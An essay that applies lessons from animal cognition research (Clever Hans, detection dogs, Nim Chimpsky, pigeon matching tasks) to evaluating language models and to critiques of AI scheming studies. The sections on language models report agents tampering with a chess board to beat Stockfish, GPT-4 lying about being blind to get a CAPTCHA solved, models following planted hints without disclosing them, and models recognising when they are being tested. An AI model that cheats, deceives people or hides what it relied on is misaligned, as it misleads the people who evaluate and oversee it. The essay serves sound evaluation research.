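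People still misdescribe the signal that Clever Hans responded to. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, writes that Hans read facial expressions, while Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, mention an exhalation. Pfungst found that breathing made no difference and that Hans still responded when questioners turned their backs, provided they moved their heads. A blind test works even if the tester is wrong about the signal.

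Stumpf went too far in the other direction when he took Hans's failures as support for the view that hoofed animals cannot think in concepts. The experiments established how Hans had been getting his answers, but he was only one horse, and he had earned carrots for years by watching people. His failures therefore could not show what all hoofed animals are able to learn.

### Detection dogs and their handlers

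Similar problems have turned up in police work. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams, each made up of a handler and a dog trained to find drugs or explosives. They used a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives (UC Davis, 2011). They told the handlers that red paper marked the location of a target scent in two of the four rooms. None of the rooms contained a target scent, but two had hidden sausage and tennis balls to distract the dogs. Each team searched each room twice. In these 144 searches, the handlers reported 225 alerts, which are trained responses, such as sitting or barking, that a dog gives when it finds its target.

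In the marked rooms, more alerts came at the paper marker than anywhere else, including the places with sausage and tennis balls. The marker did not change the average number of alerts per search, but searches with no alerts were more common in the unmarked rooms.

The dogs may have been reading cues from handlers who slowed down or looked at the paper. But the researchers recorded alerts when handlers reported them, so some may have been scoring errors by handlers who saw an alert because they expected one. Lit recommended repeating the study with video cameras.

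In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 59 dog-handler teams searching three areas, the last of which was empty. They told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two hidden scents. False alerts were similarly common in both groups. In another experiment with 53 of the teams, accuracy was similar whether an experimenter who knew the scent's location watched the search or faced the wall.

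This seems to conflict with the result from the church, but DeChant and colleagues told handlers how many scents there were and never where they were, so the handlers had no location to give away. Knowing the number did not even affect how strongly handlers said they had expected to find a scent in the empty area. The experiment therefore shows little about handlers who firmly believe that a scent is in a particular place. However, dogs in amateur sport teams looked back at their handlers more often when the handlers did not know how many scents to expect, which suggests that dogs consult their handlers.

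Cues can also come from the test materials. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes how a group of medical detection dogs suddenly got much worse at their task. Guest and colleagues found that a difference in how people had prepared the urine samples had helped the dogs during training. Some samples had held a dip stick, a strip used for chemical tests, and others had not. Blinding the handlers would not have removed this cue, because it was in the sample.

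A 2026 study of explosive-detection dogs, *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, shows how thorough the precautions have become. Neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target. The handler turned away while the dog searched. The operator watched by video and entered the number of the box at which the dog alerted, and software then turned on a green or red light. Blinding both people helped keep the handler's expectations from influencing the dog and the operator's from influencing the record.

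### Apes and their teachers

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams taught apes to communicate with signs or plastic tokens. The most famous anecdote from this work is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" when her teacher pointed to a swan and asked what it was. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird, since both were in front of her.

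The Columbia University psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky could make sentences. His team recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, and Nim seemed to follow rules. For example, he put "me" or his own name after verbs such as "hug" about five times as often as before them. Terrace submitted a paper claiming that a chimpanzee could create a sentence. As he recalls in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, he withdrew it after watching videotapes of Nim and his teachers in slow motion.

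In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) analysed three and a half hours of these tapes and found that 87% of Nim's utterances came directly after a teacher's. This alone would not be very unusual, since the figure for children at a similar stage is 69%. Nim differed more from the children in what he signed. About a third of his utterances repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added nothing, compared with 18% of the children's. He added to the teacher's signs in only 7% of his utterances, compared with 21% for the children. He also often signed at the same time as his teacher, usually because he had interrupted.

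Neither Nim's teachers nor the many fluent signers who observed them had noticed how much he depended on prompts. The prompts are visible even in a set of photographs of Nim signing "me hug cat". His teacher signs "you" while he signs "me", and "who?" while he signs "cat".

Terrace and colleagues also examined films of other apes. In a film about Washoe, all 35 of her combinations of two or more signs followed a prompt or a similar utterance by her teacher. In one scene, her teacher pointed to a doll and then to the cup it was in, and Washoe signed what the film translates as "baby in my drink". The films are a much smaller sample than the tapes of Nim, but Terrace and colleagues reasonably assume that they show the apes at their best.

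These findings weakened the evidence for grammar much more than the evidence for vocabulary. Schoenemann (2022) notes in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* that Washoe used signs correctly in double-blind tests of their meanings.

*Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, 1993) reports a later, stronger test of grammar, in which the bonobo Kanzi and a two-year-old girl were given the same 660 spoken sentences, all new to both of them. Many were odd, such as a request to put pine needles in the refrigerator, so Kanzi could not rely on what people usually do with the objects. According to *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?*, he got 74% right and the girl 65%. To avoid giving away answers, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror for 416 of Kanzi's commands, and other people in the room usually wore headphones that played loud music.

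Schoenemann concentrates on 20 pairs of commands that use nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "Pour the lemonade in the Coke". An ape that understood the words but ignored their order might always do the more natural thing and so get one command in each pair wrong. If it guessed, it would get both right in about five of the 20 pairs. By Schoenemann's count, Kanzi got both right in 14. Four of those 14 pairs included a command given without the full precautions. Excluding them, he got both commands right in 10 of the remaining 16 pairs. An ape that guessed would do that well about once in 600 attempts.

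The psychologist Clive Wynne objects that the scoring was much too generous. When the experimenter asked Kanzi to pour juice in an egg, he sniffed and shook the bowl with the egg in it, and the experimenter repeated and reworded the command several times before he obeyed. The researchers scored this as correct. The blinding was also incomplete, because the mirror hid the experimenter's movements but Kanzi could tell from each repetition that he had not yet done what was wanted. Scorers who did not know the command could avoid part of this problem by recording the first thing he did with the objects.

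Savage-Rumbaugh's side replies that most of Kanzi's mistakes were not reversals, which are the mistakes one would expect if he did not understand word order. The original scoring lists only two clear reversals in the 40 commands. His results are therefore reasonably good evidence that he understood word order in short commands, but not that he had mastered English grammar. They also show that blind testing can support a claim about an animal as well as refute one.

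### Cues given to language models

A language model receives only its input, so it cannot watch its tester's head. A researcher can save an exact copy of that input and run it again with one line removed. This makes cues much easier to control than they were with Hans. But people still write the questions, choose which answers to publish and decide what counts as success.

| Source of the problem | Animal example | AI counterpart | Control |
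|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's behaviour | Hans's questioners | Wording that suggests a response | Fixed prompts, with and without the suggestion |
| A helper who contributes to the result | Nim's teachers | A person who steers the model or selects its outputs | Blind testing and a record of every run |
| The test materials | Dip sticks in urine samples | Answer options that give away the answer | A baseline with the question removed |
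| The scorer's expectations | Handlers who report alerts | A researcher who interprets ambiguous outputs | Automatic scoring |

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that some AI researchers are repeating the mistakes of the ape-language projects. They examine studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. They complain that many of these studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, fail to specify what would count as evidence, and describe models as though they had human intentions.

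In several of the studies, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then gave it a conflicting instruction. If it kept pursuing the goal, they interpreted this as scheming, although it may just have been following the more emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless subject. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If models waver as often about desserts as about shutting themselves down, conflicting instructions would be enough to explain both.

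In one chess experiment, AI agents played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some agents tried to win by altering the record of the board, especially after the researchers told them they could not win by normal play. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. To measure how much the researchers' statement contributed, they would have to compare the rates with and without it, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

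The chess researchers also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, because the agent might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it might just have made a bad move. A program that compared the board before and after each turn would detect tampering without anyone having to guess what the agent intended.

How much a suggestion matters depends on the claim being tested. Hans's questioners gave him the answer. A sentence about being unable to win by normal play gives an agent a reason to cheat, but the agent still has to work out how. The experiment is therefore good evidence that o3 could tamper with the board, and weaker evidence about how often it would do so unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues make the same distinction between capability and propensity. A propensity that appears only under pressure may still be important, because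 ordinary users also write demanding prompts.

A follow-up question can reveal more about the right answer than the original wording does. Suppose a model guesses at yes-or-no questions and gets 50% right, and the tester asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers. The model's score rises to 75% if it changes its answer half the time, and to 100% if it always does. The repeated commands to Kanzi could have helped him in a similar way. Testers can prevent this by deciding on the follow-ups in advance and using them after right and wrong answers alike.

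A tester can also do part of the model's work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its safety report described how the model had pretended to be blind to try to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep computer programs out of websites. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. The full transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. In a better experiment, the person operating the browser would not know what the researchers hoped to see and would do only what the model asked.

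Selective reporting can be just as misleading. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a researcher who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. Publishing only a successful run would make the model look reliable. The "water bird" anecdote has the same weakness, because nobody reported how often Washoe combined signs that made no sense together. AI researchers can avoid this problem by reporting every run. Summerfield and colleagues credit researchers who study AI scheming with high standards for releasing data and code.

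Cues in the materials are harder to see. For example, the correct option in a multiple-choice test may be longer or more carefully worded than the others. Testers can check for this by showing the model the options without the question. With four options, guessing should produce a score of about 25%, so a model that scores 45% must either be using cues in the options or have memorised the test.

A high score without the questions shows that the test is flawed, but not how much the flaw raised the model's normal score, because the model may know some of the answers it could also have guessed from the options. One solution is to remove the questions that several models can answer from the options alone and compare the models on the rest.

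Another method is to plant a cue on purpose, as Pfungst did when he moved his head. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and added hints about the answer. Some hints were another person's answer, and others were hidden in the metadata. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer. They did not always mention the hint in their written reasoning, but Summerfield and colleagues are inconsistent about how often they did. One passage reports that the models acknowledged the hint in 20–30% of cases, and another that they failed to acknowledge it in 20–30%. Either way, asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out whether it used a cue, just as Pfungst could not have learned about the signals by asking Hans's questioners, who did not know they were giving them.

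A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. If it then behaves differently, the results will be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere, even though recognising the test does not give it the answers. When researchers ask them to, models can often distinguish transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the models are aware of their own situation. Similarly, a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use and by checking the results against how models behave outside tests.

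### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum, but they could check his answer afterwards by comparing their numbers. This is the strongest form of blind test because it blocks signals that the tester has never thought of. It requires a question whose answer nobody knows in advance but people can check later.

Testers can easily produce simple questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A computer can generate a new calculation and work out the result only after the model has answered. Researchers can also ask the model for forecasts and wait to see what happens. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stricter test, since their solutions are not in any book or training text.

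In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Nobody knew this proof beforehand, so no hint, leading question or flaw in the materials could have revealed it. The checking was automatic, so the result did not depend on a sympathetic scorer. Any earlier failures would affect an estimate of how reliable the models are, but not whether they had found a proof.

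People can still contribute to a solution that they don't know. A mathematician may choose a promising problem, suggest a method or recognise that an approach isn't working. To claim that a model worked alone, its developers would need to show what people had contributed. But even substantial guidance of this kind is very different from the nod that stopped Hans at the right number, because the person giving it doesn't know the answer.

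The proof is much weaker evidence of breadth. It shows that the models could solve one extremely hard problem in mathematics, a subject in which computers can check answers unusually well. There is no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a model has given good advice or understood what a customer wants. Models can also be much better at mathematics than at other tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven benchmark scores showed. To support a claim of breadth, AI systems would have to answer open questions in many unrelated fields, and their developers would have to report how often the systems tried and failed.

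## Passing a test by a task-specific rule

Clever Hans got his answers from signals that people gave him. A subject can also pass a test without such help by learning a task-specific rule, which works for the items in the test but not for other cases of the ability the tester has in mind. Blinding the tester does not prevent this, because the subject does not rely on signals from the tester.

In the 1960s, D. N. Farrer trained three chimpanzees on matching-to-sample. In this task an animal sees a picture, called the sample, and then has to choose the same picture from a row of several. The chimpanzees got more than 90% right, as they would if they had understood that the two pictures had to match. But they could still choose the right picture when Farrer left out the sample.

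Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975) explain in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* that Farrer's chimpanzees had memorised the answers. Farrer had used 24 displays of four pictures, and the correct picture in each display never changed. In *Position*, Rane and colleagues mention 17 separate rules, but their explanation is the same. Showing the displays in a different order did not affect the scores, but fading out parts of a display or mirroring its pictures lowered them.

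### Memorising and matching

Bruner and his colleagues had the same trouble with rhesus monkeys. They trained 21 of them on 40 two-choice problems, and after most sessions they added trials without the sample. These trials showed that eleven monkeys had memorised the problems and the other ten were matching. The ordinary scores did not distinguish the two groups, which had needed about the same amount of training. When there were only 10 or 20 problems to learn, nine monkeys out of ten memorised them. One monkey with long practice got 98% right on 200 four-choice problems without seeing any samples.

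If a display shows a star and a circle, and the star is always correct, a monkey can learn to press the star without using the sample. Counterbalancing prevents this by showing the same two symbols in four versions, so that either can be correct and either can be on the left. A monkey that ignores the sample then gets only half of them right. None of the 13 monkeys that Bruner and colleagues trained only on fully counterbalanced and shuffled problems showed signs of memorising.

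Partial counterbalancing was not enough to rule out memorisation. Some monkeys matched on the problems that required it and memorised the answers to the rest, so a tester had to check the results for each problem. An overall score can hide memorisation. A monkey that has memorised 14 of 40 two-choice problems and guesses on the other 26 will average 27 correct answers, a score that guessing alone would reach only about 2% of the time.

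When the team introduced a large counterbalanced set, the monkeys that had been memorising switched to matching and became as accurate as the others. The trials without a sample had shown how these monkeys were passing the test, but not whether they could learn to match.

### Larger sets of pictures

Researchers once thought pigeons couldn't learn matching as a general rule, because the birds kept failing with new pictures. Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample* describes a 1988 experiment that changed this view. One group of pigeons trained with two cartoons, a duck and an apple. Another trained with 152, each of which appeared once a day in new combinations. The first group learned the task in about 25 sessions and the second in about 360. When both groups were tested with new cartoons, the first did no better than chance, while the second got 80% right, the same as with its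 training cartoons.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. With n pictures and two choices, the number of possible displays is

displays = 2n(n − 1)

because any of the n pictures can be the sample, any of the others can be the wrong choice, and the right choice can be on either side. Two pictures give four displays, which a pigeon can easily memorise. With 152 pictures there are 45,904.

In 2008, Bodily, Katz and Wright varied the number of pictures more systematically. According to Rane and colleagues, the pigeons memorised small sets, such as 24 pictures, and switched to a rule with larger sets of up to 768. The task and the type of picture stayed the same, so a tester who used only the small set would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the species.

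The change can be gradual. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports on a related task, judging whether two pictures are the same or different. Nutcrackers, birds of the crow family, showed some transfer to new pictures after training with only eight, whereas pigeons and two species of monkey had shown none at that set size. The nutcrackers' scores with new pictures rose steadily each time the training set doubled, and matched their scores with trained pictures when the set reached 128. A yes-or-no verdict on whether nutcrackers "have the concept" would leave out most of this information.

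Wright also considered three possibilities for what pigeons learn when they don't learn the rule. He trained them on six of the 12 displays that three cartoons can make, then tested them on the other six and on new cartoons.

| What the pigeon has learned | Untrained displays of the same cartoons | New cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| The look of each whole display | Chance | Chance |
| A separate rule for each cartoon ("if duck, choose duck") | Good | Chance |
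| To choose whatever matches the sample | Good | Good |

He expected the second result, in line with the accepted explanation at the time. But pigeons that pecked the sample once, or not at all, before choosing were at chance on both tests. Those that had to peck it 20 times did as well on both tests as in training, even though they too had trained with only three cartoons. Pigeons that pecked ten times fell in between. So a small detail of the training, the number of pecks, determined how general the learning was. Wright thinks the extra pecks directed the pigeons' attention to the sample and its relation to the choices.

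### Breaking one correlation at a time

Besides memorising, a subject may take a shortcut by applying a general rule to the wrong property. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace faced this problem in their 2000 study of how macaques represent number. If every dot is the same size, a card with eight dots has twice as much black as a card with four, so a monkey could order the cards by the amount of black without attending to number.

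The obvious control is to give every card the same amount of black, but then the dots on the eight-dot card have to be half as large, and the monkey can go by dot size. No single set of cards solves this, because

total black = number of dots × average dot size

and holding one of these quantities constant ties the other two together. Rane and colleagues report that Brannon and Terrace used seven sets, each directed at a different way of solving the problem without number. In one of them the dots varied in size almost at random. A monkey that does well on all seven could still be using a different shortcut for each, but if the sets come mixed together it would have to recognise which set it was facing. Number is a much simpler explanation at that point.

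The same method works for AI. Mitchell (2023) mentions, in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a system that classified photographs of skin tumours partly by whether they included a ruler, since photographs of harmless tumours seldom did. Testers could break that correlation by adding rulers to photographs of harmless tumours. Breaking the correlation is harder when the correlated property is something a language model has learned about the world, as in the experiments on transitive inference below.

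### The trap tube and its control

A transfer test keeps the principle of a task and changes everything else the subject could have relied on. The trap tube shows how hard it is to design one. The animal has to use a stick to push food out of a clear horizontal tube without losing it in a trap beneath a hole in the middle. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to capuchin monkeys in 1994, and only one learned to solve it. They then turned the tube over, so the trap was on top and could not catch anything. The monkey still avoided the trap, which suggested that it had learned a rule about where to push and did not understand what the trap did.

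But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. In 2005, Silva, Page and Silva gave similar problems to adult humans, who also preferred to put the stick into the end of the tube farther from the reward, even when they didn't need to. When a table had a hole that could not trap anything, people still avoided the side with the hole, though they presumably knew how holes work. Since adults fail this control, an animal that fails it may still understand traps.

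Success with the inverted tube is more informative. When another team let great apes rake the food towards themselves, two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it worked, which a fixed habit of avoiding it could not explain. The same three apes failed when they had to push the food away.

Amanda Seed and her colleagues published a better design in 2006. Their tube had two traps, only one of which could catch the food. The food had to pass one of them, so an animal could not succeed by avoiding every trap, and it lost its reward if it chose the wrong side. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a version for pet dogs, with handles that let a dog tilt the tube instead of using a stick. Over many trials, an animal could still learn to recognise the harmless trap by its appearance. Ruling this out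 requires another transfer test, with traps that look different.

Such transfer has been rare. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* summarises a study in which four species of great ape failed to apply what they had learned from one trap problem to another that worked on the same principle. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that two of six chimpanzees developed a successful strategy for the trap tube but showed no sign of understanding why it worked. Three- and four-year-olds had much the same limitation, while five- and six-year-olds mastered the task.

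Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to transfer tests in general. A researcher who uses one assumes that the new task is similar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it. They argue that nobody has a principled way to choose how similar the task should be. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about reasoning from one new task. It matters less for finding out how far an ability extends, because a series of increasingly different tasks can show where success stops.

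### Transitive inference in language models

If Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cara, then Ann is taller than Cara. This reasoning is called transitive inference, and researchers have tested it in animals from primates to insects. Most of the animals pass, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*. Rane and colleagues tested transitive inference in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to show what methods from animal research could add to AI evaluation.

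| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains (A against C, B against D) | 100% |
| Animals in order of real size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Choices with feedback and no stated relation | 40% |

In the three middle tasks, the prompt listed six relations that put seven items in order, and the researchers asked about every possible pair. They used "bigger" in some prompts and the symbol ">" in others, which should not matter to a system reasoning from the relations. The animal names are a control like those of Brannon and Terrace. When the animals are in their true order, a model can answer from what it knows about elephants and mice, without using the listed relations. It has no such knowledge about random strings, and when the order of the animals is reversed, what it knows favors the wrong answers.

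The last task copied the usual procedure for animals. The model saw two unrelated words, chose one, and was told whether the choice was correct. Word A was always correct against word B, B against C, and so on up to G, with ten trials for each of the six pairs. GPT-4o learned these pairs within three to five trials. Rane and colleagues then paired words that had not appeared together, such as B and F. They avoided the ends of the series because A had been correct every time, so a subject could choose it without inference. The model scored 40%, which they describe as roughly chance, and they concluded that it had no general ability for transitive inference.

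The 40% is weaker evidence than it looks, because without a word such as "bigger", nothing in the feedback implied that the seven words formed an order. They could have worked like rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own version of the task. A subject that has seen only neighbouring pairs cannot know how the other pairs should turn out, so its choices show what it tends to assume rather than how capable it is.

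Animals do not necessarily reason their way through this task either. Allen (2006) notes that some researchers attribute the animals' success to associative conditioning, and Drake University's *Relational learning* reports that pigeons differ in how they solve the task. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired only the pigeons that were not relying on how often each item had earned a reward. GPT-4o's lack of a tendency that many animals have therefore does not show that pigeons are better at logic.

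Geerts and colleagues also trained small networks of the same general type as language models, and some learned a clearly task-specific rule. In each training example, a network received the neighbouring pairs from a new random order of seven images, with labels showing which image ranked higher, and then had to answer a question about one of those pairs. It learned to do this almost perfectly. When the researchers asked about pairs that were not neighbours, it performed at chance unless the pair included an image from one end of the order. Inside the network, they found components that located the same pair earlier in the input and copied its label. Networks that also trained on more distant pairs did learn to infer their order from the neighbouring pairs, so the first networks had failed because their training never required this inference.

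Training variety matters for networks much as it does for pigeons. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained networks on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks memorised them and did worse on new orders given in the prompt. Networks that saw all the orders about equally often handled new orders well but recalled the trained ones poorly. Over a fairly wide range between these extremes, the networks could do both.

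The same study, published in November 2026, comes closest to a retest of GPT-4o's results. Russin's team tested 22 open-weight language models on five kinds of real-world fact, such as countries' populations, giving 110 combinations of model and kind of fact. When the models had to answer immediately, they were more accurate with true orders than with reversed ones in 81 combinations. Letting the models reason step by step first improved accuracy on reversed orders in 98 combinations. So the weakness that Rane and colleagues found still appears in immediate answers, and reasoning usually reduces it.

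People have this weakness too. Russin and colleagues gave 99 adults statements that ranked nine animals by weight. Those who read a shuffled ranking made more errors than those who read the true one, particularly when the right answer conflicted with the animals' real weights. As with the inverted trap tube, a failure common among adults is poor evidence that a subject lacks the ability being tested, because the subject may just have trouble setting aside what it knows.

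The researchers also looked for the two methods inside one of the models, Qwen3-32B. Erasing its internal information about rank made it worse at recalling familiar orders but did not harm the answers it gave after reasoning. Disabling 32 of the components that read the prompt had roughly the opposite effect. The model apparently stores the orders it knows and has a separate way of working out new ones, so a test on familiar facts might measure only what it has stored.

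These models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, or connection strengths, and did not include the leading commercial systems. Russin's team also stated all the relations in a single prompt, so the study doesn't show whether current models would pass the task with feedback. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to learn from the results of its own actions, suggests that they might. The experiment would be inexpensive to repeat, preferably in two versions, with the model told in only one of them that the words form an order.

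### Altered alphabets

If the string abc changes to abd, how should pqrs change? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter moves one place forward. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 did better than people on most of a set of analogy tests that included puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that familiarity with the alphabet was helping GPT-3, so they wrote versions with an altered alphabet. If k came after s, the answer would be pqrk. Other versions replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &.

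*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a study that compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 136 people. The people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did substantially worse with the altered ones. Another test used grids of digits with a blank to fill in. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that moving the blank away from the bottom right corner hardly affected people but caused problems for the models.

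This is a well-designed transfer test, largely because Lewis and Mitchell also gave it to people. An altered alphabet might make a puzzle harder for reasons unrelated to analogy, such as the effort of keeping track of an unfamiliar order. Their scores show that this effort is small for people, though it could be larger for a model.

These results come from older models. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and unlike current models, the three tested did not reason at length before answering. Yet *Structural Ranking* states the finding in the present tense, as a fact about language models in general. No one seems to have published a retest of the altered alphabets on the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether the weakness remains.

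*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solved puzzles like the one above, using the ordinary alphabet, after seeing two examples. They struggled more when a letter had to move backwards, as in the change from bcd to acd. One of them got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it copied the unchanged last letter perfectly. This may be partly because text contains far more alphabetical sequences that run forwards than backwards. If so, even these puzzles partly measure familiarity.

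### When is an item new?

Data contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is the AI equivalent of Farrer's 24 displays. The model may have stored the answer with the question, in which case a correct answer doesn't show whether it could have worked the answer out. Mitchell describes an early sign of this in GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021. It did much better on coding problems published before 2021 than on later ones. A tester can make this comparison without access to the training data, but the later problems could also have been harder, so the tester should check how people did on both groups.

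When a test is contaminated, the score doesn't show whether the model has the ability, so the tester needs new items to find out. Bruner's monkeys memorised, but this likewise did not show that they were unable to match.

With a pigeon, the tester knows every picture it has seen in the experiment, but a picture that seems new to the tester may not seem new to the pigeon. In one early study, pigeons learned matching with red and green and then did fairly well with yellow and blue. This may not have been transfer. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* explains that pigeons tend to see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have been treating the new colours as old ones. Test items have to be new as the subject perceives them.

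Too much novelty can make a test miss an ability that the animal has. Pigeons are wary of unfamiliar things, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited* warns that this alone can disrupt their matching. One solution is to put familiar items into new combinations. *Sameness May Be a Natural Concept That Does Not Require Learning* tested pigeons that had trained with colours by replacing one of the two choices with another familiar colour that had never appeared with that sample. The results suggest that the birds were locating the matching colour. Pigeons may therefore detect sameness even after training with a few colours, when an ordinary transfer test would miss it.

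Both parts of the problem are worse for a language model, because its training data are vast and often secret. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data but said that it had searched them for passages from the test questions. Mitchell points out that such a search misses questions that are very similar but not identical, and similar questions are enough for approximate retrieval. Nobody has a good measure of which questions a model treats as similar, so a tester may be making the same mistake as the researchers who thought that yellow was new.

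Keeping the questions secret is the most direct remedy. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how François Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles for ARC, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, and kept 200 of them private. Commercial models took a separate "semi-private" test. These models usually run on their developer's computers, so the tester has to send the company the questions, which makes secrecy hard to maintain. Private questions also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. The other 800 puzzles were public, which let developers train on the same type of puzzle. A high score on the private ones therefore shows transfer to new puzzles of a known type, like the pigeons' success with new cartoons.

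Another remedy is to have a computer generate new questions for each test. Russin's team did something similar when they put common names in an arbitrary order of height, since no model could have learned beforehand who was taller. This prevents a model from passing with memorised answers, but it could still pass by a task-specific rule. Geerts's networks had no fixed order to memorise, because every training example used a new random one, yet they learned only to find a pair and copy its label. They would have kept scoring nearly perfectly on any number of new questions from the same generator. The researchers discovered the rule by asking about pairs that were not neighbours, which training had never included.

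## Choosing between simple and rich explanations

Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* discusses experiments from 2000 and 2001 in which Brian Hare and colleagues made a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one compete for food. The subordinate could see two pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant chimpanzee. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. They showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent, so they were not just attracted to food near barriers.

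The subordinate may have understood what its rival could see, which would require theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Or it may have relied on behaviour-reading, which means predicting what others will do from observable things such as their posture, gaze direction and what stands in front of them. Both explanations predict the same choice. According to Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, three decades of experiments had only deepened the disagreement by 2013.

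### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not credit an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one can explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog had learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat the movement, but anyone who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

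Morgan's canon can mean that researchers should deny the higher faculty or only that they should not yet accept it. On the first reading, researchers would conclude from the food experiments that chimpanzees do not understand seeing, at least until better evidence arrives, while on the second they would leave the question open. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the first reading to Morgan, but Fitzpatrick finds in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Morgan went back and forth between the two.

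Morgan based the canon on evolution. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two premises:

1. An animal that has a higher faculty must also have the lower one.
2. A new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

Morgan argued that if a lower faculty already produces a behaviour, a higher one would bring no advantage there, so the behaviour is no reason to think the higher one evolved. He also held that evolution can increase or reduce each faculty separately, which seems to allow a higher faculty without a lower one. Sober earlier rejected Morgan's argument. He and Clatterbuck now call it good, though they do not set out to defend Morgan's canon itself.

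Even if both premises are true, apes might have evolved an understanding of beliefs because it helped them in complicated alliances, and then used it in a food contest where a simple rule would have been enough. The contest would then be poor evidence that apes understand beliefs, but it would not be evidence that they don't.

Modern defenders of the canon usually argue instead that lower explanations are simpler, that lower processes are more common in nature, and that people are too ready to see human thought in animals.

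### Are lower explanations simpler?

Sober uses orders of intentionality to make "lower" precise. A first-order mental state, such as a dog's belief that a bone is in the yard, is not about anyone's mental states. A second-order state, such as the dog's belief that its owner sees it digging, is about a first-order state.

Even if every animal with second-order states also has first-order ones, that doesn't support Morgan's canon. It implies only that second-order states can't be more probable than first-order ones. The dispute about apes is whether they have both kinds or first-order states only, and having first-order states only could still be less probable than having both. Similarly, a basket is at least as likely to contain at least one apple as at least two, but exactly one apple isn't necessarily more likely than exactly two.

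Sober then compares explanations by how well they should predict new data, using a formula called the Akaike Information Criterion:

score = log(probability of the data, with the best-fitting parameters) − number of parameters

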